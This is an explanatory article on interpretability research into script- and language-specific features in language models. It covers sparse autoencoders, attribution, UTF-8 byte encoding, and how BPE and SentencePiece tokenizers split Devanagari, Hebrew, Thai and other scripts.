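# How language models represent non-Latin scripts, and how to test claims about script-specific features

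## What it means to say that a feature detects a script

A large language model is a neural network that reads text in small pieces and predicts which piece comes next. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work internally, try to work out what those numbers represent. They often link a single number, which they call a feature, to a language. For example, a researcher runs Hindi and English text through a model, finds a number that is high on the Hindi and near zero on the English, and reports that this feature detects Hindi.

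Even if a feature is correctly measured to fire on Hindi text, that is, take a value above zero, it may not be detecting Hindi. Hindi text differs from English text in many ways, and any of them could make the feature fire. The most obvious difference is the script. Hindi is written in Devanagari, and a feature that responds to Devanagari letters will fire on Hindi and on everything else in that script. A feature may also respond to only part of a character, because many models read rarer characters as byte tokens, which are fragments of a character's computer code. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) saw this in a small model they studied at the AI company Anthropic. The model read many Arabic letters as two fragments. One feature typically fired only on the last fragment, while a different feature fired on the first.

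Or the feature may fire on the spaces between Devanagari words. Unicode treats spaces, commas, quotation marks and the digits 1, 2, 3 as belonging to no particular script. A Hebrew feature in the same small model fired strongly on whitespace and punctuation as well as on Hebrew letters. Because a space isn't Hebrew, such a feature must be responding to the surrounding text.

A feature that seems to detect a script may instead respond to any unfamiliar text. *A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (2026) looked for language-specific neurons in ParsBERT, a model trained only on Persian, and found that neurons classed as specific to Japanese dominated almost every layer. The paper attributes this to how much Japanese script differs from Persian, but neurons that react to any unfamiliar text might produce the same count. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) found 781 language-specific neurons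 for Hindi in Llama-3.1, 681 for Chinese and 1,492 for Tibetan. Tibetan is presumably the scarcest of the three in the training data, so the ranking is consistent with an effect of unfamiliarity but is far from proving it.

Finally, the samples may differ in topic. If the Hindi sample comes from cricket reports and the English one from software manuals, a cricket feature will look like a Hindi feature. Translations of the same sentences remove this problem, and *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used them in ten languages: English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Vietnamese, Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Thai and Arabic. But Thai is the only one in Thai script, and Arabic the only one in Arabic script. A feature that responds to Thai letters would therefore behave identically to one that responds to the Thai language on every sentence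 in that set.

### Script and language

The Unicode Consortium defines a script as a collection of symbols used to represent text in one or more writing systems. Several languages can therefore share a script, and a single language can be written in several scripts.

Hindi, Marathi, Sanskrit and Nepali are all written in Devanagari, according to the Unicode Consortium. A feature that fires on Hindi but not on Marathi therefore cannot be responding to Devanagari in general. It could still be responding to particular letters. *Camellia* (2025), a test of cultural bias in models for Asian languages, notes that Marathi has letters that Hindi lacks, and two languages rarely use their shared letters equally often.

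Hindi and Urdu are the reverse case. They are closely related and share much of their grammar and everyday vocabulary, but they use different scripts, with Urdu written in a form of the Arabic script. Formal Hindi borrows its learned words from Sanskrit, while formal Urdu borrows them from Persian and Arabic, so a pair of news sentences will differ in vocabulary as well as script.

Serbian comes closest to allowing a clean experiment because it is written in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. The two alphabets correspond one to one, so a short program can change a sentence's script without changing its language, wording or meaning. Hindi is also written in Latin letters, mostly in informal writing, but the spelling is less standardized, so a mechanical conversion may produce text unlike anything in the model's training data.

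### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A model first splits a text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words, characters or bytes. It turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the vectors to compute an update, then adds it to them. The running total at one token's position is called the residual stream. Each layer also contains a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and the elements of the MLP's inner vector are called neurons. A neuron's activation is its value at one token.

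Many neurons are hard to study because they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Someone who tested it only on Korean text and English encyclopedia articles might well have called it a Korean neuron. They explain such neurons by superposition, in which the model represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. Languages can share neurons with little confusion because a passage is seldom in two languages at once.

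A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train afterwards to undo the mixing. It takes a vector $x$ of activations and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions out of a large stock. Each direction is a feature. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the encoder computes how strongly feature $i$ is present,

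$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the feature directions $d_i$ and a constant $c$:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Training minimises the average of $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, so that most features are zero at most tokens, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts relative to the first.

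In a toy case, the model's vectors have two numbers and the SAE has three features, with directions $d_1=(1,0)$, $d_2=(0,1)$ and $d_3=(-0.6,-0.8)$. The encoder weights equal these directions, and $b_i$ and $c$ are zero.

| Token | $x$ | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_3$ | $\hat{x}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari letters inside a word | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 | (3, 0) |
| Devanagari letters opening a word | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | (2, 1) |
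| English word | (−3, −4) | 0 | 0 | 5 | (−3, −4) |
| Digit | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | (0.88, −0.16) |

Two numbers can represent three features here because the features are rarely active together. The digit is reconstructed inaccurately because none of the available directions fits it well, and it also weakly activates feature 1. The arithmetic doesn't determine what each feature should be called. Based on these four tokens, feature 1 could be "Devanagari", "Hindi" or "anything but English".

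Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Searching through the features can't reveal anything the reconstruction leaves out, so failing to find a Hindi feature in an SAE is weak evidence that the model has none.

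*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "unit" for both neurons and SAE features, and much of what follows applies to both. The paper calls a unit language-associated if it fires mainly on one language, as measured by a selection score, whatever the reason it fires.

### Two senses of "feature attribution"

Researchers use the phrase "detects a script" for two operations. In one, someone reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and labels it, for example, "Hindi". When there are millions of features, a language model usually does this instead, and public directories such as Neuronpedia publish the automatic labels.

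Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested labels of this kind on Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. Karne took features that were labeled with a subject matter and fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, then checked whether they also fired on the Serbian translation. The features failed to fire on the Serbian up to four times more often than on an English rewording. They also failed up to 1.35 times as often when the same Serbian sentence was written in Cyrillic as when it was in Latin letters. A reader could not have predicted either gap from the labels. Because Karne chose features that already fired on English and Russian, the gap between languages is an upper bound, but this choice does not affect the gap between scripts. A label therefore needs to be tested on passages other than those used to produce it, with the meaning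 held fixed and the language or script changed.

The other operation attributes an output to its causes. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines "feature attribution" as scoring how much each part of the input, such as a token, influenced the model's output. It uses "component attribution" for scores given to internal parts, such as neurons. These terms can be confusing because scoring an SAE feature counts as component attribution. If a model continues a sentence with a Hindi word, feature attribution scores how much each earlier token contributed to that word, and component attribution can score how much each SAE feature did.

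Attribution scores can also mislead. Suppose a model produces Devanagari whenever at least one of two features is active, and both are active. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so a method that removes features one at a time gives each a score of zero, even though together they determine the output. Gradient-based methods avoid removing features one by one by estimating how the output would respond to a tiny change. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that these methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference, and that the associations count as causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. Researchers can check an attribution score by changing the token or the feature and seeing whether the output changes as the score predicts.

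A feature can have a correct label even if the model does nothing with it, so researchers need separate evidence for what the feature means and for whether the model uses it. A high attribution score is evidence only that the model uses the feature.

### Four claims

"This feature detects Hindi" can stand for any of four claims, each of which needs evidence that the ones above it do not:

1. The unit fires more on this text than on the text in the comparison set.
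2. The unit responds to the script.
3. The unit responds to the language, whatever the script.
4. The model uses the unit in producing its output.

The ten-language comparison can show that a feature fires more on Thai text than on text in the other languages. Every rival explanation so far is compatible with that result, so the comparison alone cannot establish whether the feature responds to the Thai language or to Thai letters.

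To say that a unit responds to Devanagari is to predict that it fires on Marathi and Nepali as well as Hindi, and that it does not fire when the same Hindi sentence is written in Latin letters. The Arabic-script feature found by Bricken and colleagues meets the first half of this prediction, since it fires on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% at its strongest activations. The feature therefore has high specificity, meaning that the script is usually present when the feature is active. Its sensitivity, or how reliably it is active when the script is present, was lower. In the examples they inspected, the feature missed the common prefix "al-", and another Arabic-script feature fired there instead. The researchers also chose this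 feature because a computer can easily recognise its script, so it is weak evidence about typical features.

A unit that responds to Hindi in any script should fire on Hindi in both Devanagari and Latin letters, but not on Marathi. Units like this seem to be harder to find. Verma and colleagues selected language-associated units separately for native and romanised text in Llama-3.2-1B and measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The similarity was typically below 0.3. Karne compared Serbian in its two scripts and found an average of 0.73. These results conflict less than they appear to, because Karne counted every feature active at the end of a sentence, while Verma and colleagues counted only units that a selection score had tied to a language. Most features could stay active when the script changes, even if the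 ones that look most like language detectors do not. A unit may also respond to a combination of language and script, firing on Hindi in Devanagari but not on Marathi or romanised Hindi, and it is then best described as a detector of Hindi in Devanagari.

A model may not use a unit that detects a script or a language. An SAE learns from activations alone, so in principle a feature could record a regularity in the training text that later parts of the model ignore. Bricken and colleagues tested for this by setting their Arabic feature to zero, and the model's predictions of Arabic-script tokens got worse. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) added a residual-stream direction that separates native from Latin script. Llama-3.1-8B then answered a Hindi question about time management, written in Devanagari, using Hindi in Latin letters. This is good evidence that the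 model can act on script separately from language, but the direction is spread over all layers and is not a single unit.

Verma and colleagues show most clearly why this step matters. They split the neurons selected for Hindi into those still selected when the words of each sentence were shuffled and those selected only in normal word order. Silencing the first group multiplied the model's perplexity on Hindi, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2.79. Silencing the second group multiplied it by only 1.08, close to the 1.06 for randomly chosen neurons, even though these neurons had also been selected for Hindi.

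## Checking how the tokenizer splits non-Latin text

A tokenizer splits text into tokens. A feature has one activation value per token, so these splits limit what the feature can respond to. If the tokenizer splits Hebrew into fragments of letters but keeps English words whole, a feature that fires on fragments will look like a Hebrew feature. This is easy to check in advance, because a tokenizer runs on a laptop without the model.

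### From characters to bytes

Unicode gives every character a number, called its code point. The Hebrew letter ש has the code point U+05E9, written in hexadecimal (base 16). UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, writes each code point as one to four bytes. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, or 00 to FF in hexadecimal. Basic Latin letters, digits and ordinary spaces take one byte each. Hebrew, Arabic and Cyrillic letters take two, and most characters from South, Southeast and East Asia take three.

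In binary, U+05E9 is 10111101001. UTF-8 puts the first five digits after the prefix 110, which marks the start of a two-byte character, and the last six after the prefix 10. This gives 11010111 10101001, or D7 A9. D7 is the lead byte and A9 is a continuation byte. All scripts share the same 64 continuation bytes, which run from 80 to BF (Jang, Arnett and Blevins, 2026, *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?*). A9 alone is therefore not evidence of Hebrew. It is also the second byte of the French letter é, which is encoded as C3 A9.

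| Word | Code points | UTF-8 bytes | Number of bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| שלום (Hebrew, "peace") | 4 | D7 A9, D7 9C, D7 95, D7 9D | 8 |
| град (Serbian, "city") | 4 | D0 B3, D1 80, D0 B0, D0 B4 | 8 |
| grad (the same word) | 4 | 67, 72, 61, 64 | 4 |
| हिन्दी (Hindi, "Hindi") | 6 | E0 A4 B9, E0 A4 BF, E0 A4 A8, E0 A5 8D, E0 A4 A6, E0 A5 80 | 18 |

Writing the same Serbian word in Latin instead of Cyrillic letters halves the number of bytes. Devanagari writes most vowels as signs attached to a consonant, and Unicode gives each sign its own code point. The Hindi word therefore has six code points: three consonants, two vowel signs, and the virama, which joins न to द.

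The lead byte often narrows down the script, and sometimes the second byte is needed as well.

| Characters | Lead byte | Second byte |
|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic, basic block | D0 to D3 | not needed |
| Hebrew letters | D7 | not needed |
| Arabic, basic block | D8 to DB | not needed |
| Devanagari | E0 | A4 or A5 |
| Bengali | E0 | A6 or A7 |
| Tamil | E0 | AE or AF |
| Thai | E0 | B8 or B9 |
| Modern Georgian letters | E1 | 83 |
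| Japanese kana | E3 | 81 to 83 |
| Common Chinese characters | E4 to E9 | rarely needed |
| Korean syllables | EA to ED | rarely needed |

A feature that responds only to the lead byte E0 would fire on Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Thai, four languages from three unrelated families. Lead bytes can also make a feature seem to distinguish languages that share a script. The letters of standard Arabic begin with D8 or D9. Persian and Urdu add letters such as گ, which begins with DA, and ی, which begins with DB. A feature that responds to DA and DB would therefore fire on Persian and Urdu but hardly ever on Arabic.

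Punctuation can also be misleading. Bengali sentences end with the danda (।), a full stop that many Indian scripts share. Unicode places it in the Devanagari block, so its bytes are E0 A5 A4 even in Bengali text. A feature that responds to the bytes E0 A5 will fire at the end of Bengali sentences, and a researcher who sorts characters by Unicode block will count those sentences as partly Devanagari.

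Two texts can look identical but differ in their bytes. The Korean syllable 강 can be stored as one code point, which takes three bytes (EA B0 95), or as three code points, one for each letter, which take nine bytes. A standard conversion called NFC combines the three code points into one. In *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) gave every tokenizer they compared the same NFC text. A comparison of features needs the same precaution.

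### Byte-level byte-pair encoding

Many current tokenizers use byte-level byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds longer tokens out of bytes. Training begins with 256 tokens, one for each byte value. A fixed rule cuts the training text into chunks, roughly one word each with the space before it. The training program counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs within the chunks, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

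A toy training text has six chunks, each a Hebrew word with a space (byte 20) in front: שלום, לו, שלו, לא, הוא and טוב. Every Hebrew letter begins with byte D7, so the pair 20 D7 occurs in all six chunks and merges first. The pair D7 95, which is the letter ו, occurs five times and merges next. Two pairs then tie at three occurrences each. One joins the last byte of ל to a following ו, and the other joins ו to the first byte of the next letter. Both cross the boundary between two letters because the procedure counts pairs of bytes regardless of where characters end.

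To encode a text, the tokenizer breaks each chunk into bytes and applies the merges in the order in which training produced them. With only the two merges above, שלום with its space becomes seven tokens:

| Token | What it contains | Does it point to Hebrew? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 D7 | the space and the lead byte of ש | yes |
| A9 | the rest of ש | no |
| D7 | the lead byte of ל | yes |
| 9C | the rest of ל | no |
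| D7 95 | ו | yes |
| D7 | the lead byte of ם | yes |
| 9D | the rest of ם | no |

The token 20 D7 contains a space and a Hebrew lead byte, so it is as good a cue to the script as a complete Hebrew letter. It is easy to misread because a viewer that cannot display half a letter may show it as a space followed by a placeholder. A feature that fires on it will then seem to fire on the gaps between words. In Devanagari text, a similar token forms in two steps. The pair E0 A4 occurs in most letters and merges early, and the space can then merge with that pair. The resulting token identifies Devanagari before the first letter is complete.

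These tokens are hard to recognize in vocabulary files for a different reason. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that introduced byte-level BPE, replaces each byte with a printable character before any merging. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) gives the example of न, whose bytes E0 A4 A8 become à, ¤ and ¨. If training produced no merges for them, every न takes three tokens. A reader may mistake "à" in the vocabulary for a French or Portuguese letter, but it is the lead byte of Hindi, Thai and a dozen other languages. The real letter à has the bytes C3 A0 and appears as "Ãł". A space appears as "Ġ" and D7, the Hebrew lead byte, appears as "×", so searching the file for "Ġ×" shows whether a tokenizer of this kind can merge the two.

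Printing the bytes of every token is the safest way to see how the tokenizer splits text. Decoding the whole sequence at once gives normal text, even where a character is split across tokens, and decoding tokens one at a time gives only a placeholder for each incomplete character.

### SentencePiece with byte fallback

Many models instead use SentencePiece, an open-source library. *Type-Driven Tokenization for Brahmic Scripts* (2026) notes that SentencePiece implements both BPE and Unigram, a method that starts with a large stock of candidate pieces and selects the most probable way to divide a text into them. With either method, the pieces consist of characters. SentencePiece first replaces each space with a visible mark, then combines characters into longer pieces. If a character is missing from the vocabulary, SentencePiece can fall back to that character's UTF-8 bytes, each of which has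 a reserved token. *minbpe*, a small open-source implementation of BPE, reproduces this arrangement for a tokenizer of the kind used in Meta's early Llama models.

If the vocabulary contains the space mark and the piece לו but has no entry for ש or ם, the word שלום becomes six tokens: the space mark, D7, A9, לו, D7 and 9D. Fallback produces only single bytes, so this kind of tokenizer never produces two-byte fragments such as E0 A4. It also happens after merging is finished, so the space mark cannot merge with D7. The same Hebrew word can therefore begin with a token that hints at the script in one model and with a space token that doesn't in another, and a result about "the space before Hebrew words" may not carry over between them.

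### Spaces and vowel signs under GPT-2's rule

The rule that splits text into chunks matters as much as the merges, because no merge can cross a chunk boundary. Cerebras (2022), a chip company, published code adapted from OpenAI's that contains GPT-2's rule. It splits text into English endings such as 's, runs of letters, runs of digits, and runs of other symbols. Each run may begin with one space, and any remaining whitespace forms separate chunks.

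A single space between two words goes in the same chunk as the second word. If there are several spaces in a row, the last one goes with the word and the others form a separate chunk. Line breaks and tabs never go in a word's chunk. Even a space in a word's chunk becomes a separate token if the vocabulary has no merge between it and the bytes that follow.

For Devanagari, the trouble lies in what counts as a letter. The rule's pattern for letters is `\p{L}+`, meaning one or more characters that Unicode classes as letters. Unicode classes vowel signs and the virama as marks, so each of them ends the run. Llama-3 and Qwen3, from Alibaba, use a modified rule. Chaudhary (2026), in *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer*, explains that a run of letters may there begin with almost any one character, not only a space. A vowel sign then attaches to the letters after it, although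 it belongs to the consonant before. Newer rules count marks as part of the word. The word हिन्दी divides as follows:

| Character | Unicode class | Chunk under GPT-2's rule | Chunk under the Llama-3 and Qwen3 rule | Chunk if marks count as part of the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ह (with the space before it) | letter | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ि | mark | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| न | letter | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| ् | mark | 4 | 3 | 1 |
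| द | letter | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| ी | mark | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Every chunk yields at least one token, so under GPT-2's rule this word can never take fewer than six, however much Hindi the training text contained. Regmi and colleagues use this fact to compute a minimum for each language without training anything. For Nepali, the minimum is 4.67 tokens per word under the letters-only pattern and 1.14 when marks count as part of the word. They also trained pairs of tokenizers that differed only in this pattern, and those needed 4.78 and 1.58 tokens per word, respectively. Raising the share of Nepali in the training text from 5% to 95% changed the letters-only figure by only 1.7% and the other by 33.9%. Heavy splitting therefore doesn't prove that a language was rare in training. *Explaining and Mitigating* (2025) also found that the cutting rule and vocabulary size affect how many tokens different languages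 need for the same content, while similarity between the training and test text does not.

The tokenizer can split each chunk further, so the actual token count can exceed the minimum. GPT-2 uses an average of 10.97 tokens per Nepali word, more than twice the minimum, and each token covers an average of 1.66 bytes, a little more than half a Devanagari character. Llama-3 and Qwen3 split Nepali into chunks by essentially the same rule, but Chaudhary found that Nepali sentences take 2.58 times as many tokens as the same sentences in English with Llama-3, and 4.42 times as many with Qwen3. Since the chunks are the same, the difference must come from the vocabularies. Llama-3 uses about 1.2 tokens per chunk and Qwen3 about 2.

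These cuts create token types that barely exist in English. A correctly written Devanagari syllable never begins with a mark, but 55% of Llama-3's Nepali tokens do. A feature that fires on such tokens would fire on Nepali, Hindi, Tamil and Bengali in that model, so it could be mistaken for a detector of Indian scripts when it is responding to a side effect of the tokenizer. The same side effect may have lowered the overlap that Verma and colleagues found between native and romanised text in Llama-3.2-1B. That model's letters-only pattern breaks Hindi words at their vowel signs in Devanagari but not in Latin letters, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of token rather than the scripts.

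Regmi and colleagues classified 1,345 popular text-generation repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found the letters-only pattern in 63.3% of them. A model's family name is not enough to tell whether it has this pattern, since Qwen3 and Llama-3 have it but Qwen3.5 and Llama-4 do not. Configuration files are also unreliable. Hugging Face's software applies GPT-2's rule by default when the relevant setting is absent, and Chaudhary found that one of its tokenizer classes replaces the stored rule with a built-in one without warning when it loads. Tokenizing a word such as हिन्दी with the loaded tokenizer avoids both problems.

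Hebrew and Arabic usually avoid this splitting because everyday writing omits most vowel marks. When Regmi and colleagues restored the marks in a sample sentence, the letters-only pattern produced 6.14 times as many chunks for Hebrew and 6.50 times as many for Arabic as a pattern that includes marks. Hebrew scripture and poetry, which often include the marks, may therefore be tokenized quite differently from Hebrew news.

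### Scripts without spaces between words

Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not put spaces between words, so a run of letters can extend to the next punctuation mark or space. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) warns that chunks in such scripts can be as long as a sentence. The paper's tokenizer limits chunks to three characters for Chinese and Japanese, and to six letters with their marks for Thai, Lao, Khmer and similar scripts. Without such a limit, one token can cover the end of one word and the beginning of the next.

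Thai also has vowel signs and tone marks that Unicode classes as marks, so the letters-only pattern affects it most. Regmi and colleagues counted at least 37.4 chunks per 100 Thai characters under that pattern and 4.1 under the pattern that treats marks as part of the word. Chinese and Japanese text has almost no such marks, and the two patterns split it identically.

Tokens that begin with a space are common in English and Hindi but rare in Chinese. A feature that fires on tokens without a leading space will therefore look like a Chinese or Thai feature, even though it also fires on the second halves of long English words. Chinese and Japanese text uses a wide space, U+3000, encoded in UTF-8 as E3 80 80. GPT-2's splitting rule does not attach this space to the following word, and code that counts only byte 20 as a space will miss it.

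### How often scripts fall back to bytes

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, measured how much real text reaches a model as bytes. They ran three byte-level BPE tokenizers over 540 MB of public text in 33 languages: those of Qwen3.8, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash and MiniCPM5-2B. They separated two kinds of single-byte token that a naive count would lump together. A digit or comma takes one byte and is a complete character. Such tokens make up most of the single-byte tokens in well-covered languages, and 18% of all Qwen3.8 tokens on English web pages are single bytes. Bytes from 80 upward, in contrast, appear alone only when the tokenizer has broken a character apart. Their share of all tokens varied enormously:

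| Language | Qwen3.8 | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | MiniCPM5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.003% | 0.004% | 0.033% |
| Thai | 0.063% | 13.4% | 0.29% |
| Hindi | 0.12% | 4.76% | 8.41% |
| Arabic | 0.21% | 0.14% | 22.5% |
| Hebrew | 0.22% | 12.3% | 43.9% |
| Chinese (web) | 0.44% | 0.79% | 2.16% |
| Korean | 1.30% | 1.95% | 3.47% |
| Bengali | 1.56% | 17.6% | 46.0% |
| Khmer | 12.2% | 50.3% | 96.0% |
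| Amharic | 45.1% | 88.3% | 88.7% |

The same text can therefore contain almost no byte tokens in one model and many in another. In MiniCPM5-2B, comparing Bengali with Thai also means comparing characters split into bytes with whole characters, which is mostly not the case in Qwen3.8.

The table's percentages understate the splitting because they leave out fragments of two or more bytes. For Khmer, 50.3% of MiniMax's tokens are single bytes, and its tokens average 1.51 bytes overall, so the rest average about two bytes. A Khmer character has three bytes, which makes nearly every token a fragment of a character. MiniCPM5-2B, at 1.05 bytes per token, splits the same text almost entirely into single bytes.

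Lead bytes are especially likely to be merged into longer tokens. When Zhang and colleagues combined the Qwen3.8 counts in a typical mix of training text, continuation bytes made up 88% of the high single-byte tokens and lead bytes only about 12%. If the tokenizer split every broken character into single bytes, there would be one lead byte for every one to three continuation bytes. Most of the continuation bytes must therefore follow a longer token that already contains the lead byte. Looking for script cues only among single-byte tokens will miss most of them.

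Model developers rarely publish what they trained on, so the researchers estimated these tokens' share of the training data under six assumed mixes of languages, code and mathematics.

| Tokenizer | Five mixes without an extra share for less common languages | Mix with an extra 10% for less common languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 | 0.15% to 0.27% | 0.66% |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 0.31% to 0.84% | 3.4% |
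| MiniCPM5-2B | 0.64% to 1.7% | 5.3% |

They checked these estimates against the models' weights. Each token has an embedding, the vector with which the model begins processing it, and training changes the length of that vector. Of the 128 high-byte values, thirteen can never occur in valid UTF-8. In all four models tested, these thirteen were the only high bytes whose embeddings looked untrained, which is strong evidence that the models did train on the other 115. The weights are a less reliable guide to how often each byte appeared in training. Frequencies inferred from embedding lengths matched the text-based estimate closely for MiniMax and to within a factor of four for Qwen3.8-27B, but were more than fifty times too low for Qwen3.5-9B and MiniCPM5-2B.

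Even a 0.2% share of a trillion training tokens is two billion tokens, but which texts they came from matters more for interpreting a feature. In Qwen3.8, the broken characters in Chinese text are mostly rare ones without their own token, and those in Korean text are mostly syllables missing from the vocabulary. Emoji contribute many more. If a feature fires on Amharic continuation bytes, it is firing on the same tokens that encode rare Chinese characters and emoji in the training data. A control sample for an Amharic feature should therefore contain both.

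### Whether the encoding changes what a model learns

Jang and colleagues tested whether a model handles a script badly if it has to read each character in several pieces. They used small models of about 120 million parameters, each trained on a single language (Chinese, Korean, Tamil or Georgian). The models had no merged tokens. They changed only how the language's own script was encoded, and most encodings used one to eight units per character. For each language, they trained every model on the same text, with five random starts per encoding. They then measured how well each model predicted the characters of held-out sentences, giving rare characters as much weight as common ones.

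For Chinese, shorter encodings gave clearly better predictions, with a correlation of 0.91 between a model's error and the log length of the encoded training text. For Korean, the correlation was 0.69. The researchers found no significant relation for Tamil or Georgian, although the longest encoding was eight times as long as the shortest for Tamil and seven times for Georgian. They suggest that the amount of information in a character explains the difference. A Chinese character is usually a meaningful part of a word and a Korean character is usually a whole syllable, while a Tamil or Georgian character is typically one consonant or vowel.

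Korean was an exception that length does not explain. The best encoding split each syllable into exactly three parts, one for each position a letter can take, and it beat the encoding that kept syllables whole. A version that left out empty positions, giving each syllable two or three parts, lost this advantage. Regular, meaningful pieces may help a model in a way that arbitrary bytes do not.

The results come from four languages and very small models, so they are weak evidence of how a large multilingual model treats the same scripts. The researchers argue that the choice of encoding also matters for tokenizers with merges, but they did not train any. Still, the Tamil and Georgian results are a reason not to assume that models learn a script poorly just because the tokenizer splits it heavily. The tokens alone cannot show how a model's layers put split characters back together.

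### What to record before studying a feature

Four measurements show whether the texts being compared differ in how the tokenizer splits them as well as in their script. They should be made on the exact sentences the feature study will use, after NFC conversion, using the tokenizer as loaded with the model.

*Tokens per character*, the number of tokens divided by the number of code points (spaces included), measures how finely the tokenizer splits the text. Under GPT-2's letters-only pattern, the figures from Regmi and colleagues imply at least 0.64 for Hindi but only 0.21 for Arabic, so a feature that responds to short tokens could separate the two languages.

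The share of byte tokens should include every token that contains part of a character without the rest, such as a two-byte fragment or a space merged with the first byte of a character. It should exclude digits and Latin letters that are single bytes.

*The share of whitespace tokens* covers tokens made only of spaces, tabs or line breaks, including the wide space of Chinese and Japanese.

*Tokens shared with the comparison texts* is the Jaccard similarity between the sets of distinct tokens in two texts. When it is near zero, the texts have almost no tokens in common, so a feature that responds to a few particular tokens will look like a script detector. A high value can make unrelated scripts look similar. For example, Khmer and Amharic characters both begin with the byte E1 in UTF-8, so the two scripts share many tokens if the tokenizer breaks them into bytes.

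The toy tokenizer from earlier, with its 256 bytes and two Hebrew merges, gives these values for three words, each with a space in front. A real table would have the same columns, but each row would be computed from thousands of sentences.

| Text | Tokens per character | Byte tokens | Whitespace tokens | Tokens shared with " grad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " שלום" | 7/5 = 1.4 | 6/7 = 86% | 0/7 = 0% | 0/11 = 0 |
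| " град" | 9/5 = 1.8 | 8/9 = 89% | 1/9 = 11% | 1/11 = 0.09 |
| " grad" | 5/5 = 1.0 | 0/5 = 0% | 1/5 = 20% | 5/5 = 1 |

With this tokenizer, a feature that fires on any byte token would fire on the Hebrew and Cyrillic words but not the Latin one, so it would resemble a detector of non-Latin scripts. A feature that fires on free-standing spaces would fire on both Serbian words but not the Hebrew one, so it would resemble a detector of Serbian.

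## Following non-Latin text through the layers

Researchers look for features in the vectors that a model's layers compute from tokens, and what these vectors represent changes with depth. If the tokenizer splits a Hebrew letter into two single-byte tokens, the vector for one of them represents little more than that byte in the first layer. A few layers later it may represent a whole word, and near the end of the model it mostly represents the predicted next token. A search for a "Hebrew feature" may therefore find one that detects bytes at one depth and one that makes the model more likely to write Hebrew at another.

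### Rebuilding words from fragments

Two parts of each layer can combine fragments. Attention copies information from earlier tokens into a token's vector, and the MLP then transforms each vector separately. In the models discussed here, attention can't use later tokens, so a vector can contain a prediction of later text but no other information about it.

The toy tokenizer with two Hebrew merges splits שלום into 20 D7, A9, D7, 9C, D7 95, D7 and 9D. The vector at A9 starts out the same as it would for the second byte of a French é. Once attention has copied in the D7 before it, the combination identifies ש. The model first has access to the whole word at 9D, where attention can reach all the other pieces. An MLP can then add information that isn't in any single piece, such as the meaning "peace".

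A model could read Hebrew this way, but the evidence that models do comes almost entirely from English. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took English words that Llama-2-7B reads as one token, such as "cats", and split them into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". If the model rebuilds the word, the vector at "ts" should resemble the embedding of "cats". At layer 15 of 32, the vector at the last piece was closest to the embedding of the whole word in more than 80% of cases.

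Words without a token of their own need a different test. The researchers took the vector at such a word's last token and inserted it into a prompt containing an instruction to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the right word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, it did not produce the right word with a vector from any layer.

Attention seems to act first. In 5,571 two-token words, the second token attended strongly to the first in the first two or three layers, and this attention then fell by up to 90%. To test the MLPs, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" and removed the MLP outputs that resembled the whole word. This affected only about 5% of layers, but the share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random outputs had little effect. When they split the names of countries and asked the model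 for their capitals, removing the outputs that resembled the whole name cut accuracy from 88% to 41%, while removing random outputs cut it to 74%.

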